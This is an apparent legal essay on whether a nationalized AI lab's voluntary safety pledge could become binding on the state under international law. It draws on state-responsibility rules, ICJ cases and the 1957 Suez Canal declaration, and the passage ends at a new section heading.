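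Article 8 applies when a person or company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In discussing this article, the ILC presumes that state-owned companies are separate from the state unless the corporate form is merely a vehicle for fraud or evasion. It relies on decisions of the tribunal that Iran and the United States set up in 1981 to settle claims between them. In one case, the tribunal did not attribute a state-owned Iranian oil company's seizure of property to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to the state because the evidence showed that the state had used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result.

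The control must also relate to the conduct in question. In 1986 the ICJ declined to hold the United States responsible for everything done by the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels it financed and supplied. The court found that the contras' dependence on this support did not prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the alleged abuses took place. In 1999 the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for armed groups, but the ILC noted that the tribunal was dealing with the criminal responsibility of individuals, not the responsibility of states. Under the ICJ's test, a lab could depend on the government for money, computing power and most of its sales and still be acting for itself when it released a model.

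A minority stake is therefore weak evidence that a company's conduct is the state's. The 5% stakes that OpenAI reportedly proposed would not make the labs' conduct the government's. The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, a discussion of state-owned enterprises by an association of export credit and investment insurers, also gives share ownership little weight and focuses on how far the state has integrated the company into its own structure.

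Full nationalization makes attribution easier to prove, since a sole owner can appoint the managers and instruct them. If a minister orders the release of a model that exceeds the lab's own risk threshold, the release is an act of the state under Article 8. But if the managers make that decision themselves, and the government has kept the company separate and stayed out of its decisions, the release may not be an act of the state, even though the state owns every share.

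### Approval and adoption in the Tehran Hostages case

Article 11 covers conduct that was not the state's when it happened but that the state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. Of all the articles, it covers the situation most like a government taking on a company's pledge. It rests largely on the ICJ's judgment about the American embassy in Tehran.

On 4 November 1979 militants overran the US embassy in Tehran in about three hours and took its staff hostage. Neither the police nor any official tried to stop them. The International Court of Justice (1980) held that the attack itself was not an act of the Iranian state, because there was not enough evidence that any state body had told the militants to attack. Three days before the attack, Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, had urged students to step up their attacks on the United States and Israel, but the Court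 considered this too general to be an order to seize the embassy. He reportedly telephoned the militants on the evening of the attack to congratulate them, but the Court held that congratulations after the event did not change the attack's independent and unofficial character.

In the Court's view, however, the occupation that followed became an act of the state, and the militants became Iran's agents, because Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to continue it. On 5 November the foreign minister announced that the militants had the government's "endorsement and support". On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former Shah and returned his property to Iran. Other Iranian authorities complied with this policy.

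The telephone call was praise for what other people had already done, while the decree determined what would happen next and the authorities acted on it. The Court's own wording was less neat, because it also used "approval" and "endorsement" for the later phase. The International Law Commission accepted that wording as sufficient in the circumstances, but distinguished approval from adoption more sharply for other cases. Governments often approve of something in general terms without taking responsibility for it, so Article 11 requires a state to identify the conduct and make it its own, clearly and unequivocally. A state can do this through actions as well as words, and it can adopt only part of the conduct.

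A minister who congratulates a lab on its safety framework has probably not adopted it for the state, much as Khomeini's telephone call congratulating the militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran did not make the seizure an act of Iran. But a government has probably adopted the lab's research program if it decides to continue the program as its own and directs its agencies to do so.

### Why attribution is not enough

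Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The ICJ had approached the Tehran case in the same way, asking whether the acts were Iran's and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations. Those obligations were not in doubt, because Iran had joined the Vienna Conventions of 1961 and 1963, which required it to protect diplomats and consuls, and had a 1955 treaty with the United States. These duties made Iran responsible even for the attack that was not its own act, since it had done nothing to prevent it. Without any such duties, the militants could still have become Iran's agents, but their conduct would not have breached any obligation of Iran's.

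Suppose that a nationalized lab, on a minister's written orders, releases a model that exceeds the lab's own risk threshold. The release is clearly an act of the state. A foreign government that complains must still name an obligation that the state has broken, and it cannot rely on the pledge, because the pledge was the company's promise and was never binding in international law. The state may well have broken some other rule. If the lab's AI agents attacked another country's power grid on the government's orders, for example, that country could rely on the general rules that protect every state from such interference. But those rules do not require a state to publish risk thresholds or to hold back a model that exceeds them.

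The International Law Commission explains that Article 11 governs only the attribution of conduct to a state, and that whether the conduct was wrongful depends on the adopting state's own obligations. Article 11 therefore does not supply the missing obligation. The original actor may have been a private party whose conduct international law did not regulate. For example, international law generally does not regulate an AI company's decision to release a model.

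A claimant might reply that signing a pledge is also conduct, so a state that can adopt the seizure of an embassy can also adopt the making of a promise. An arbitral decision from 1956 gives this argument some support. Crete, while it was an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire, began to breach a concession for running lighthouses. Greece later acquired the island, endorsed the breach and continued it, and the tribunal held Greece liable partly for that reason. A state can therefore be liable for the breach of a promise that it did not originally make.

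But Greece had adopted Crete's breach of rights that the concession holder already had, and nobody has comparable rights under the Seoul pledge. The ILC also says that the rules on who can commit a state have "nothing to do with" attribution. A state can be responsible for any local official's misconduct, but very few officials can make a promise on its behalf. If a government adopted the signing of the pledge as its own act, other states would have a statement by the government, but a court would still have to ask whether the government had meant to be bound by it. In practice, a government that clearly said the company's promise was now its own would have re-issued the pledge, so there would be little need for Article 11.

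The articles can apply to an obligation that a state has created by itself. Article 12 applies whatever the origin of the obligation, and the ILC gives France's 1974 undertaking on nuclear tests as an example of one that arose from a unilateral act. Under Article 13, an act breaches an obligation only if the state was bound by it when the act took place. If a government re-issued the lab's pledge in June, it could not have breached that promise by releasing a model in March.

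### Five things a government might do after a takeover

Suppose that a government has bought all the shares in a lab that signed the pledge at Seoul, and that the pledge and the lab's safety framework are still on its website. The government could do any of the following:

1. Say nothing and leave the old pledge online.
2. Praise the pledge, for example by calling it a model for the industry.
3. Keep the pledge as internal policy, by ordering the lab's managers to go on following it.
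4. Re-issue the pledge publicly in the government's own name.
5. Declare it to other states, in diplomatic notes or in a statement at the United Nations.

If the government says nothing, the only evidence other states have is the company's pledge and the fact that the government has not removed it. A government may leave a web page up because it stands by the text, or because nobody has thought about it. Silence can mean more in some contexts. In the Tehran case, the ICJ found Khomeini's refusal to order the militants out of the American embassy more significant because he had told a different group to leave an Iraqi consulate. Similarly, if the government took down most of the lab's old policies but kept the pledge, keeping it would look deliberate. The United Nations records that the ILC's special rapporteur discussed silence in 2003 together with estoppel, the rule that a state may not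 go back on a clear representation if another state has relied on it to its detriment. A rival government that wanted to rely on the pledge would do better to ask in writing whether it still applied, since a failure to answer a direct question is harder to explain away.

When a minister praises the company's pledge, other states have a statement from the government, which they did not have before. It shows that the government knows what the pledge contains and approves of it. But the minister is still talking about the company's promise, and could have said the same when the company was private, as ministers did at Seoul. Such praise is more ambiguous after the takeover, because a government that praises the policy of a company it owns may seem to be describing its own plans.

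An internal policy has more effect on what the lab does. Once the government has ordered the managers to follow the pledge, their compliance is conduct on the state's instructions. But the government is instructing its own company, and can normally change the order without asking anyone. The order may still be useful as evidence. In the Anglo-Iranian case, the Court used an Iranian law of 1931 to work out what Iran had meant when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Britain objected that the law was a purely domestic text, written in Persian, which Iran had never communicated to other governments. The Court replied that Iran had published the law and that other governments had had about twenty years to examine it, but added that the law could not itself be the basis of the Court's jurisdiction. A published order to a lab could likewise help a court interpret something the government had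 said to other states, but a secret order would be of little use to those states.

If the state re-issues the pledge, it makes the promise itself, so other states no longer need to argue that the company's words have become the government's. Much then depends on how the government edits the text. If it only adds its crest to the Seoul document, it will have published a list of "voluntary commitments" by "organisations" that take advice from their home governments. A text beginning "the government will not deploy" would instead say what the government itself will do. Either version would leave open whether the official who issued it could bind the state, whether the government meant to be bound, and whether the promise was specific enough.

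By declaring the pledge to other states, a government adds an audience entitled to hold it to its legal obligations. It also uses a channel meant for legal business between governments, as Egypt did in 1957 when it registered its declaration on the Suez Canal with the United Nations, a year after nationalizing the canal company. A diplomatic note would make it difficult for the government to say later that it had only been addressing customers or voters. But sending a text to other states does not by itself make it the government's promise. The 1933 concession was in the records of the League Council, and the Court still asked what Iran had promised Britain. If a government sent the Seoul text to every foreign ministry with a covering note describing it as the policy of a company it happened to own, it would be informing other states of that policy without promising them anything.

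## The Suez Canal declaration of 1957: a state restates duties after a nationalization

Egypt took the last two of these steps after it nationalized the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956. On 24 April 1957, President Gamal Abdel Nasser's government issued a formal declaration on how it would run the canal. Egypt adopted some of the company's tolls and plans as its own commitments and repeated a duty it already had under a treaty. This is the closest precedent for a government re-issuing a nationalized AI lab's pledge, but the treaty makes it weaker than it first appears.

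### The dispute over the canal

The company had run the canal since 1869 under a concession from Egypt, and the British government was its largest shareholder. A separate treaty, the Constantinople Convention of 1888, required the canal to stay open to ships of every flag in war and peace. In a statement now in an archive file titled *Middle East*, the Egyptian Mission to the United Nations maintained that the company was an Egyptian one like any other, and that nationalizing it did not affect Egypt's international commitments. France argued that the convention had confirmed the company's concession, so only a new international agreement could change how the canal was run. France's argument resembled Britain's failed argument in the Anglo-Iranian case that a company's concession could also be a treaty.

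In August 1956, 22 states met in London, and 18 of them supported an international board for the canal, but Nasser rejected the proposal. On 13 October the Security Council unanimously set six requirements for any settlement. They included free transit without discrimination, tolls fixed by agreement with the users, and keeping the canal's operation out of any country's politics. Within weeks Israel, Britain and France invaded. Egypt blocked the canal during the fighting, and it reopened in April 1957 after United Nations teams cleared it.

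Egypt issued its declaration alone, but it asked for comments first. In March the foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi, gave the Americans a draft and said that "comments will be welcomed", according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*. The Americans and the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, replied with suggestions. In the American version, given in the department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt*, Egypt "undertakes" to keep the canal open and limit the tolls. In the final text, the Egyptian government is only "determined" to do so.

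### What Egypt promised

The full declaration is in the UN Security Council's *Supplement for April, May and June 1957* (1957). Its main promises had different origins.

| Subject | Egypt's promise | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Free and uninterrupted navigation for all nations, within the limits of the 1888 convention | Treaty |
| Tolls | Tolls as in a 1936 agreement; increases of more than 1% in twelve months only by negotiation or, failing that, arbitration | Egypt's agreement with the company, with arbitration added |
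| Works | Maintenance and development of the canal, including the company's eighth and ninth programs | The company's own plans |
| Money | 25% of gross receipts to a development fund | New; Egypt said the company had set aside less |
| Complaints | Arbitration of complaints about discrimination or breaches of the canal's regulations | New procedure; the ban on discrimination came from the treaty |
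| Compensation | Arbitration of claims over the nationalization, unless the parties agreed | The Security Council's requirements of 1956 |

Egypt already had a 1936 agreement on tolls, but it was with the company it had just nationalized. Under the ICJ's reasoning in the Anglo-Iranian case, such an agreement gave other governments no rights. By restating the agreement in a declaration to the world, Egypt gave shipping nations a commitment they could at least try to hold it to.

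The company's works programs are the nearest equivalent to an AI lab's safety framework. The company had drawn them up for its own use, and Egypt then cited them by number and said that the canal's development would include them. Egypt also allowed for "such improvements to them as are considered necessary", without saying who would decide. The signatories at Seoul similarly reserved the right to change their approach.

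### Why the declaration looked binding

In the last paragraph of its declaration, Egypt described the text, "with the obligations therein", as an international instrument that it would register with the United Nations. Fawzi repeated this in his covering letter. The Helsinki Final Act, by contrast, later ruled out registration. Egypt also promised passage to "all nations", not just to the parties to the 1888 convention.

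Hammarskjöld registered the declaration at once. In a carefully worded reply, he wrote that he had done so because he understood Egypt to consider the text an international engagement under Article 102 of the Charter. According to a note in *Middle East*, a file among his papers on Suez, the UN Secretariat follows the submitting state's view of whether a text is an international agreement. It had already registered other unilateral declarations, such as those by which states accept the ICJ's jurisdiction. Registration was therefore good evidence of how Egypt wanted others to see its declaration, but it did not settle whether the declaration was binding.

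The note also cites a committee at the 1945 conference that drafted the Charter. The committee understood "agreement" in Article 102 to include a unilateral engagement that the state it benefited had accepted. But several of the states that Egypt's declaration benefited were unwilling to accept it.

Egypt had said that it "would take the necessary steps" to accept the ICJ's jurisdiction. It did so on 18 July 1957, with effect from 24 April and on condition of reciprocity (Fawzi, 1957). But the acceptance covered only disputes under paragraph 9(b) of the declaration, which were disputes about the 1888 convention between its parties. The Court therefore could not hear a complaint that Egypt had broken its promises on tolls or works. The United States could not use the clause because it was not a party to the convention.

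For other disagreements about the declaration, Egypt promised only a settlement "in accordance with the Charter". Australia asked whether this meant the Security Council, where a permanent member could protect Egypt with its veto. France had said in April that the declaration would be worth far more if the Court could also hear disputes about the declaration itself, but Egypt did not make that change.

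### Reactions in the Security Council

The Security Council debated the declaration on 26 April, two days after Egypt issued it. The UN Security Council's *776th Meeting* (1957) records the morning's speeches, and its *777th Meeting* (1957) records the afternoon's.

Britain, France and Australia objected that Egypt could withdraw the declaration unilaterally because it had issued it unilaterally. The Australian delegate thought that registration gave the text no more force than any other official Egyptian statement, and that other states could invoke Egypt's obligations only as long as Egypt continued to recognize them. He would have liked Egypt to say that it considered the declaration "a binding engagement of a permanent nature". The Cuban delegate wanted a treaty because he thought a government's declarations last only as long as the government.

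Iraq welcomed the declaration as a binding instrument, and the Soviet delegate considered its binding status settled, since Egypt had asked to register it and Hammarskjöld had agreed. The British delegate replied that the Soviet Union would hardly like it if the power controlling the Bosporus could set the terms of passage by unilateral declaration. China's delegate asked how binding such a text was, how long others could rely on it and how registration affected it. He did not try to answer but suggested judging Egypt by how it ran the canal.

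Most of these legal opinions matched the speakers' interests. Britain and France had gone to war over the canal and wanted a negotiated agreement, so they had good reason to belittle Egypt's alternative. Sweden's view is more useful as evidence. Its delegate understood the declaration to bind Egypt internationally, and thought Egypt had written the last paragraph to give this obligation legal form. Yet he also called an agreement between Egypt and the canal's users urgent, which suggests that Sweden considered the declaration binding but insufficient.

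The Americans mostly avoided the legal question. They thought the declaration did not fully meet the Security Council's six requirements, chiefly because Egypt had not provided for organized cooperation with the users, but they would accept the new system provisionally. American ships would pay Egypt only under protest, because they risked having to pay the old company as well. Australia added that shippers were returning to the canal out of economic need, and that nobody should take this as acceptance of the declaration.

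The Nuclear Tests judgments later weakened the doubters' case on one point, because they did not leave France free to revoke its promise at will. The Cuban objection also looks weaker now, since Egypt left its declaration in place long after Nasser's death in 1970.

France suspected that Egypt had chosen the words "within the limits of" the 1888 convention so that it could continue to keep Israeli ships out of the canal, as it had long done despite a Security Council resolution of 1951. The suspicion proved justified. On 17 May 1957, according to COJS's *May 17, 1957 Suez Canal Crisis*, Nasser's spokesman announced that no ship under the Israeli flag would pass, citing the right of self-defense and Article 10 of the convention. Egypt could claim to be keeping its promise while it excluded one country's ships, because it had promised no more than its own reading of the treaty allowed.

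### How the ILC used the example

The ICJ never had to decide whether the declaration was binding, so its place in the law depends largely on how the ILC treated it. The ILC's special rapporteur discussed it as an example in his eighth report, issued in 2005. He recorded that Egypt had addressed the whole international community, had carried out the declaration and had never modified it, although it kept Israeli ships out until the peace treaty of 1979. The canal's users had continued to send ships through under the 1888 convention, "sidestepping the question" of whether the declaration was valid. He concluded that the declaration might be a unilateral act, "at least formally", or might simply carry out the convention.

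He also quoted two scholars who drew opposite lessons. Vladimir Degan thought Suez proved that a state may find it in its own interest to take on far-reaching obligations alone instead of negotiating them, and he saw no reason to doubt, in principle, that such obligations have legal effect. Rubin, who also criticized the Nuclear Tests judgments, pointed out that the Suez Canal Users' Association, which some user states had formed in 1956, had rejected the declaration as an offer. He found no consensus in the episode that a public statement is binding merely because a state intends it to be. He thought something more was necessary, such as negotiations, a favorable reaction from other states, a tribunal to receive the statement or an existing obligation behind it.

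Rubin's account fits the debate of April 1957 better. Degan explains why a government might choose this method, but he does not show that other governments accepted the result. Egypt also met much of what Rubin asked for, since it had consulted the Americans and a treaty backed its main promise.

In 2006 the International Law Commission used the example with more confidence, citing it in the commentary to five of its ten Guiding Principles. The example is good support for the points about form and audience, since Egypt made a written declaration to all states, but weak support for Principle 3, on the reactions of others. The Commission cited Suez there as a case in which other states took note of a commitment. But the passage it relied on in the eighth report describes canal users who avoided the question and a French delegate who denied that the declaration was firm. The only other reactions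 in that passage are two United Nations resolutions from October and November 1956, months before the declaration.

### Comparison with a re-issued AI pledge

Egypt already owed other states free passage under the 1888 convention, so its promise of passage in the declaration is weak evidence of whether a unilateral text can create a new obligation. The promises on tolls, works and arbitration are better evidence because no treaty required them, but they were also the ones on which the ICJ had no power to hear disputes.

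Almost everything in a re-issued AI pledge would likewise have no basis in a treaty. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not oblige states to apply it to their national security activities. A government could not create the missing treaty obligations alone.

The canal also had identifiable users. The Users' Association had a defined membership, and its purpose included helping members exercise their rights under the 1888 convention, according to its founding declaration in Tractatenblad (1957), the Dutch treaty series. Australia gave the UN Security Council figures showing that northbound cargo had quadrupled between 1947 and 1955. Member countries relied on Egypt every time they sent a ship through the canal, even if they had little choice and sometimes paid under protest.

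Other states do not use an AI lab's safety thresholds in this way. If the thresholds work, those states are spared some harm. A state that claimed to have relied on the pledge would have to show something like a research program it had slowed or a defense it had not built. The government making the pledge could help by naming the states it was addressing and inviting them to rely on the pledge, but it could not make them do so.

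Egypt's performance was easy to check because shippers knew whether their ships got through and what toll they had paid. The public release of an AI model is just as visible, but the Seoul pledge also covers how a company tests its models and whether it develops a dangerous one, which outsiders cannot see. A government could supply much of this information by publishing test results or admitting foreign inspectors. It could also copy Egypt's arbitration clause, under which the president of the ICJ would choose the third arbitrator if the two sides could not agree on one. China's advice to wait and see was reasonable for a canal, but with a dangerous model, other states might not learn that the government had broken its promise until the model harmed them.

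Registration is the easiest feature to reproduce, because a government could copy the last paragraph of Egypt's declaration and send its own text to the United Nations. Registration is not essential, since the ICJ held France to statements it had never registered. But it would show, as a diplomatic note would, that the government was addressing other states. The government could also go further than Egypt and accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about the whole text, though the United States withdrew its general acceptance of that jurisdiction in the 1980s. It could also include the word Egypt left out by writing that it "undertakes" to keep the pledge.

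## Who can make a promise that binds the state

Egypt's government issued the Suez declaration and its foreign minister sent it to the United Nations, so other states disputed the declaration's effect rather than its author's authority. After the takeover of an AI lab, a promise might come from a president, a junior official or the lab's own managers. Under Principle 4, a declaration binds the state only if the person making it has the power to bind the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power because of their office. Others who represent the state in a particular area may bind it within that area if the state has authorized them.

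The list of three offices comes from Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows their holders to conclude a treaty without producing "full powers", the document that proves a negotiator's authority. The International Law Commission found that anyone had questioned the speaker's authority in only two of the examples it studied, both times on the basis of the country's own constitution.

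A statement by a senior official is not always a legally binding promise. The American secretary of state and the Russian foreign minister gave some of the nuclear assurances that the ILC considered non-binding.

### The Ihlen declaration

The leading case on foreign ministers began with a conversation in Christiania, now Oslo, on 14 July 1919 between the Danish envoy and Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen. The envoy said that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen at the Paris Peace Conference. He added that Denmark wanted recognition of its sovereignty over the whole of Greenland and trusted that Norway would make no difficulties. Ihlen promised to look into it. Eight days later he told the envoy that "the Norwegian Government would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question", and wrote a note of his answer.

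In July 1931 Norway announced that it was occupying part of eastern Greenland, and Denmark sued. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, ruled for Denmark in April 1933 by twelve votes to two. In its judgment, available on WorldCourts, the court considered it "beyond all dispute" that Ihlen's answer bound Norway, because he had given it as foreign minister on his government's behalf, in reply to a foreign diplomat's request, on a matter within his province. Norway therefore could not contest Danish sovereignty over Greenland or occupy any part of it.

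Norway argued that Ihlen would have refused if he had known Denmark meant to extend its trading monopoly to all of Greenland. The judges replied that Norway could have foreseen this, since the monopoly dated from when Denmark and Norway governed the island together. A foreign minister who promised other states that a nationalized lab would keep to its safety framework could probably not avoid the commitment by saying later that nobody had explained what the framework required.

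The 1933 Eastern Greenland ruling leaves open whether a foreign minister's unprompted remarks can bind the state. Ihlen, Norway's foreign minister, was answering a direct request from Denmark after a week's reflection, and the Court thought that Denmark had linked the request to its own concession on Spitsbergen. A foreign minister who praised a lab's safety thresholds in a speech would have the same authority as Ihlen, but a court would have less reason to think that the speech was a promise.

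### The Rwandan justice minister's speech

The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities* (2006) is the main authority on ministers outside the three offices. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had sued Rwanda in 2002 and needed a basis for the Court's jurisdiction. One possible basis was Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which allows the Court to hear disputes about the convention, but Rwanda had joined in 1975 with a reservation excluding that article. Congo argued that Rwanda had since given up the reservation. It relied partly on a speech to the UN Commission on Human Rights on 17 March 2005, in which Rwanda's justice minister, Ms. Mukabagwiza, said that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn".

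Rwanda answered that a justice minister, unlike a foreign minister or head of government, could not automatically bind the country. But the Court observed that states increasingly authorize other representatives to bind them in specific fields, and that these may include ministers with technical portfolios and even certain officials. Mukabagwiza had spoken as justice minister and on behalf of the Rwandan people, and human rights are part of a justice minister's work. The Court therefore could not rule out in principle that a justice minister might bind the state.

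Congo still lost, because the minister's words were too general. She had not mentioned Article IX or the Genocide Convention. Even if she meant only human rights treaties, she counted agreements on corruption, weapons of mass destruction and the environment among them. She said "shortly" without giving a date, and she was presenting her government's general policy on human rights. The Court concluded that the speech was at most a very broad declaration of intent.

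Because the judges found that the content of the speech did not create a binding commitment, they did not have to decide whether Rwanda had in fact authorized the minister to make promises. Their remarks about technical ministers are therefore weak support for holding a state to one minister's word. The Nuclear Tests judgments add little support, because the French defense minister was speaking under the authority of a president who had said the same thing.

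Several governments opposed widening the group of people who can bind the state. Rodríguez Cedeño reports that Chile called a flexible rule dangerous because the state that received a promise could then decide whether the speaker had been authorized. Kenya, he reports, wanted to keep to the treaty-law categories. His draft would have let a court infer authority from the state's practice and the circumstances of the statement. In the final text of Principle 4, the ILC wrote that other representatives "may be authorized" to bind the state, which makes authority depend more on what the speaker's own government has done.

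*Armed Activities* also shows that a very senior official can fail to bind the state by acting only at home. In February 1995 Rwanda's president signed a decree withdrawing all of the country's treaty reservations, and the government published it in the official journal. The International Court of Justice held that the decree had no effect on other states because Rwanda had never notified them. Notice is a special requirement for withdrawing reservations, and France gave no formal notice of its promise in 1974. But an arbitral decision of 1856 made a similar distinction for promises. The Portuguese government had ordered its authorities to help a British subject named Croft with a claim in Portugal, but the order ran into constitutional obstacles. According to the decision, a promise to the British government would have bound Portugal, but an order to its own officials did not. A president's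 order to the managers of a nationalized lab would be much like Portugal's order.

### When the speaker breaks domestic law

Norway had also questioned whether Ihlen had the power to give his answer. Judge Dionisio Anzilotti, who dissented on other grounds, replied that Norwegian constitutional law did not concern Denmark, and that Ihlen had a duty to obtain any consent he needed at home before he answered.

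The rule for treaties is slightly more forgiving. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot escape a treaty by showing that its representative broke domestic law on the power to make treaties, unless the breach was manifest and the domestic rule was of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. In 2002 the ICJ applied this rule strictly to an agreement that Nigeria's head of state had signed with Cameroon. It held that limits on a head of state's powers are not manifest unless the state has properly publicized them, and that governments have no general duty to follow constitutional developments in other countries.

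Rodríguez Cedeño wanted to apply the same test to unilateral declarations, but he saw that a manifest breach would be hard to prove because most constitutions set out who may approve a treaty but do not mention unilateral promises. One of his earlier drafts would have let a state invoke any conflict with a fundamental rule of its domestic law. Some ILC members objected that governments could use this to evade promises they had validly made. The final Guiding Principles contain no equivalent of Article 46, so a court would have to borrow the rule from treaty law.

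Colombia's note about the Los Monjes islets shows how a foreign minister's promise can conflict with his country's constitution. On 22 November 1952 Colombia's foreign minister wrote to the Venezuelan ambassador that his government did not oppose Venezuela's sovereignty over the islets, which lie near the entrance to the Gulf of Venezuela. The ambassador accepted the same day. The Colombian constitution required Congress to approve boundary treaties, but Congress had not voted on the note. Colombians who considered the note unconstitutional challenged it before the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. In 1971 the Council declined to rule, saying that only an international court could judge such an act, but in the early 1990s it annulled the note.

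Colombia's foreign ministry had opposed the annulment, arguing that the note was an international act outside the reach of domestic law. The International Law Commission found that Colombia never challenged the commitment internationally, even after its own court annulled the note. This is good evidence that a foreign minister's promise can survive annulment by a domestic court. But the note came out of negotiations with Venezuela, which accepted it at once, so it resembles an agreement more than a promise to the world. The United Nations report on the episode is also more cautious than the Commission's finding, saying only that Colombia's position "appears to imply" acceptance.

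On 31 July 1988, King Hussein of Jordan announced in a speech to his people that Jordan was cutting its legal and administrative links with the West Bank. The Jordanian constitution prohibited giving up territory, so the king seems to have exceeded his powers. His waiver of Jordan's claim to the West Bank took effect anyway, and Jordan never again claimed to speak for the territory. According to the International Law Commission, later domestic acts confirmed the waiver. It is hard to say how much his declaration achieved by itself, because Jordan carried out the waiver and nobody had to enforce it against an unwilling successor.

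A state can also be bound by a promise from someone who had no authority to make it, if the state later confirms it. Rodríguez Cedeño proposed that this confirmation could be express or clearly implied by conduct. The ILC left this out of its ten principles, but treaty law has the same rule, and it would matter a good deal if a lab's managers made a pledge before their government did.

### The American president and Congress

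The president of the United States is both head of state and head of government, so under Principle 4 the president can make a declaration that binds the state. The US Constitution gives the president less explicit authority. It allows the president to make treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and does not mention unilateral promises. Presidents conclude most international agreements without the Senate's consent, usually because a statute allows it and sometimes on their own constitutional authority. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the orders that carried out the deal to free the Tehran hostages, but it relied on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements and warned against reading the decision broadly.

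Presidents have also acted without any agreement. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed American jurisdiction over the resources of the continental shelf. The United Nations report records that he issued an executive order the same day to carry this out, and that Congress later confirmed the policy by statute. Truman was mainly claiming a right, although he also said that the United States would settle shelf boundaries with its neighbors on equitable principles. President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before there was a treaty banning them, was closer to a safety pledge.

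Members of Congress have long disliked this freedom. In June 1969 the Senate resolved that a "national commitment" requires action by both the executive and Congress. The resolution has no legal force and covers only promises to help foreign countries with troops or money. A promise to hold back a dangerous AI model would fall outside it.

Congress might not even receive a report of a unilateral declaration. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to send it the texts of international agreements. Since September 2023, amendments have required the secretary to do so monthly and to include important non-binding instruments. The State Department accepts in its regulations under the act that a unilateral commitment may sometimes be legally binding, but does not count it as an international agreement, because an agreement needs at least two parties. Its example is a president's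 promise of money for earthquake victims in another country. A non-binding instrument is reportable only if it involves a foreign government or some other foreign body. A declaration about a nationalized lab that a president wrote without consulting anyone abroad would therefore seem not to be reportable under the act. If the White House negotiated the wording with other governments first, the declaration might become reportable.

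A later administration might argue that the declaration was void because Congress had not approved it. That argument would probably fail, because foreign governments have seen presidents make commitments alone for decades and could hardly be expected to see this one as an obvious breach of domestic law. It would be stronger if the statute that nationalized the lab had publicly reserved decisions about its models to Congress.

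The promise would be much weaker under American law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not order Texas to comply with an ICJ judgment when Congress had not made the underlying treaty obligation enforceable in American courts. A president could give orders directly to the managers of a federal lab, but the next president could cancel them, and Congress could pass a law requiring the lab to deploy the model. If the United States then broke the promise, it would still be responsible to other states under international law.

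### Speakers for a nationalized lab

Suppose six people or offices each declare that "the government will not deploy a model above the lab's risk threshold". The table ranks them by their power to bind the state, leaving aside whether they meant to and whether the words are specific enough.

| Speaker | Power to bind the state |
|---|---|
| President | By office |
| Foreign minister | By office |
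| Technology or defense minister | Possible within the minister's own field, if authorized |
| Head of a government AI institute | Unlikely without a specific mandate |
| The lab's government-appointed chief executive | None from the job alone |
| Unsigned post on the lab's website | None unless the government adopts it |

A prime minister could bind the state just as the president could, but an American vice president could not do so by virtue of the office alone, because it is not one of the three in Principle 4. In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". If that was a legal promise at all, it was binding because the president had authorized it.

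Whether a technology or defense minister could speak for the state would depend on how the government had organized the takeover. If it had put the lab under the defense ministry, the technology minister might have no say over which models the lab deployed, and a promise about them would fall outside that minister's field. The ICJ was also thinking of ministers whose field extends to foreign relations. Technology ministers can now more easily argue that theirs does, since they represent their governments at AI summits such as the one in Seoul.

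Government AI institutes mostly test models and advise. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of an agency within the Commerce Department, and the center's director does not normally make foreign policy. When the United States and Britain agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work together, the commerce secretary and the British technology secretary signed the memorandum.

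Lower officials can speak for a state when it sends them to do so. In April 1946 a member of the Geneva cantonal government told the UN that the Geneva authorities would grant it the same privileges as earlier international organizations. The United Nations report gives his statement weight because he was also on Switzerland's national negotiating team. But in 1979 Swiss government lawyers identified the promise that had bound the country as a different statement, made four months after his by the head of the Federal Political Department, then the foreign ministry.

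The website post ranks last because it comes from the lab. An unsigned text can bind a state, as the French communiqué of June 1974 did when the Court read it together with later statements, but the communiqué came from the president's office.

### A chief executive who becomes a public official

After nationalization, the lab's chief executive might draw a government salary, swear an oath and report to a minister. Two arguments support giving this person some power to bind the state. The ICJ mentioned "certain officials", and nobody is better placed to know or control what the lab deploys. If a government lets its chief executive negotiate safety measures with foreign officials, those officials may reasonably assume that the government backs the results.

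Under Principle 4, the test is whether the person represents the state toward other states, and running a state-owned business does not by itself give someone that role. A public salary may help attribute the chief executive's decisions to the state, but it does not show that the state has authorized the chief executive to make promises to foreign governments.

A government can separately authorize an agency head to deal with foreign bodies on its behalf. The Bonneville Power Administration is a federal agency that sells electricity in the American Northwest. Under a 1964 treaty with Canada on the Columbia River, each country had to name a body to work out operating arrangements with the other, and President Johnson chose Bonneville's administrator to chair the American one. The treaty and the president's order allow the administrator to make arrangements with Canada, but only about the river.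 A president could similarly authorize the head of a nationalized lab to agree on testing rules with foreign institutes, or send that person to a summit as the country's delegate. The authority would cover only the task described in the mandate.

If the lab's chief executive has no mandate from the state, a foreign government that wants to rely on the chief executive's promise should ask the foreign ministry to confirm it. Denmark asked Norway for written confirmation of Ihlen's words in January 1921. Norway refused, but this did not hurt Denmark's case in court, because Ihlen was foreign minister and his words had already bound Norway. But if a foreign ministry refused to confirm a chief executive's promise, the other government would have no promise from the state.

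## How courts decide whether a state meant to be bound

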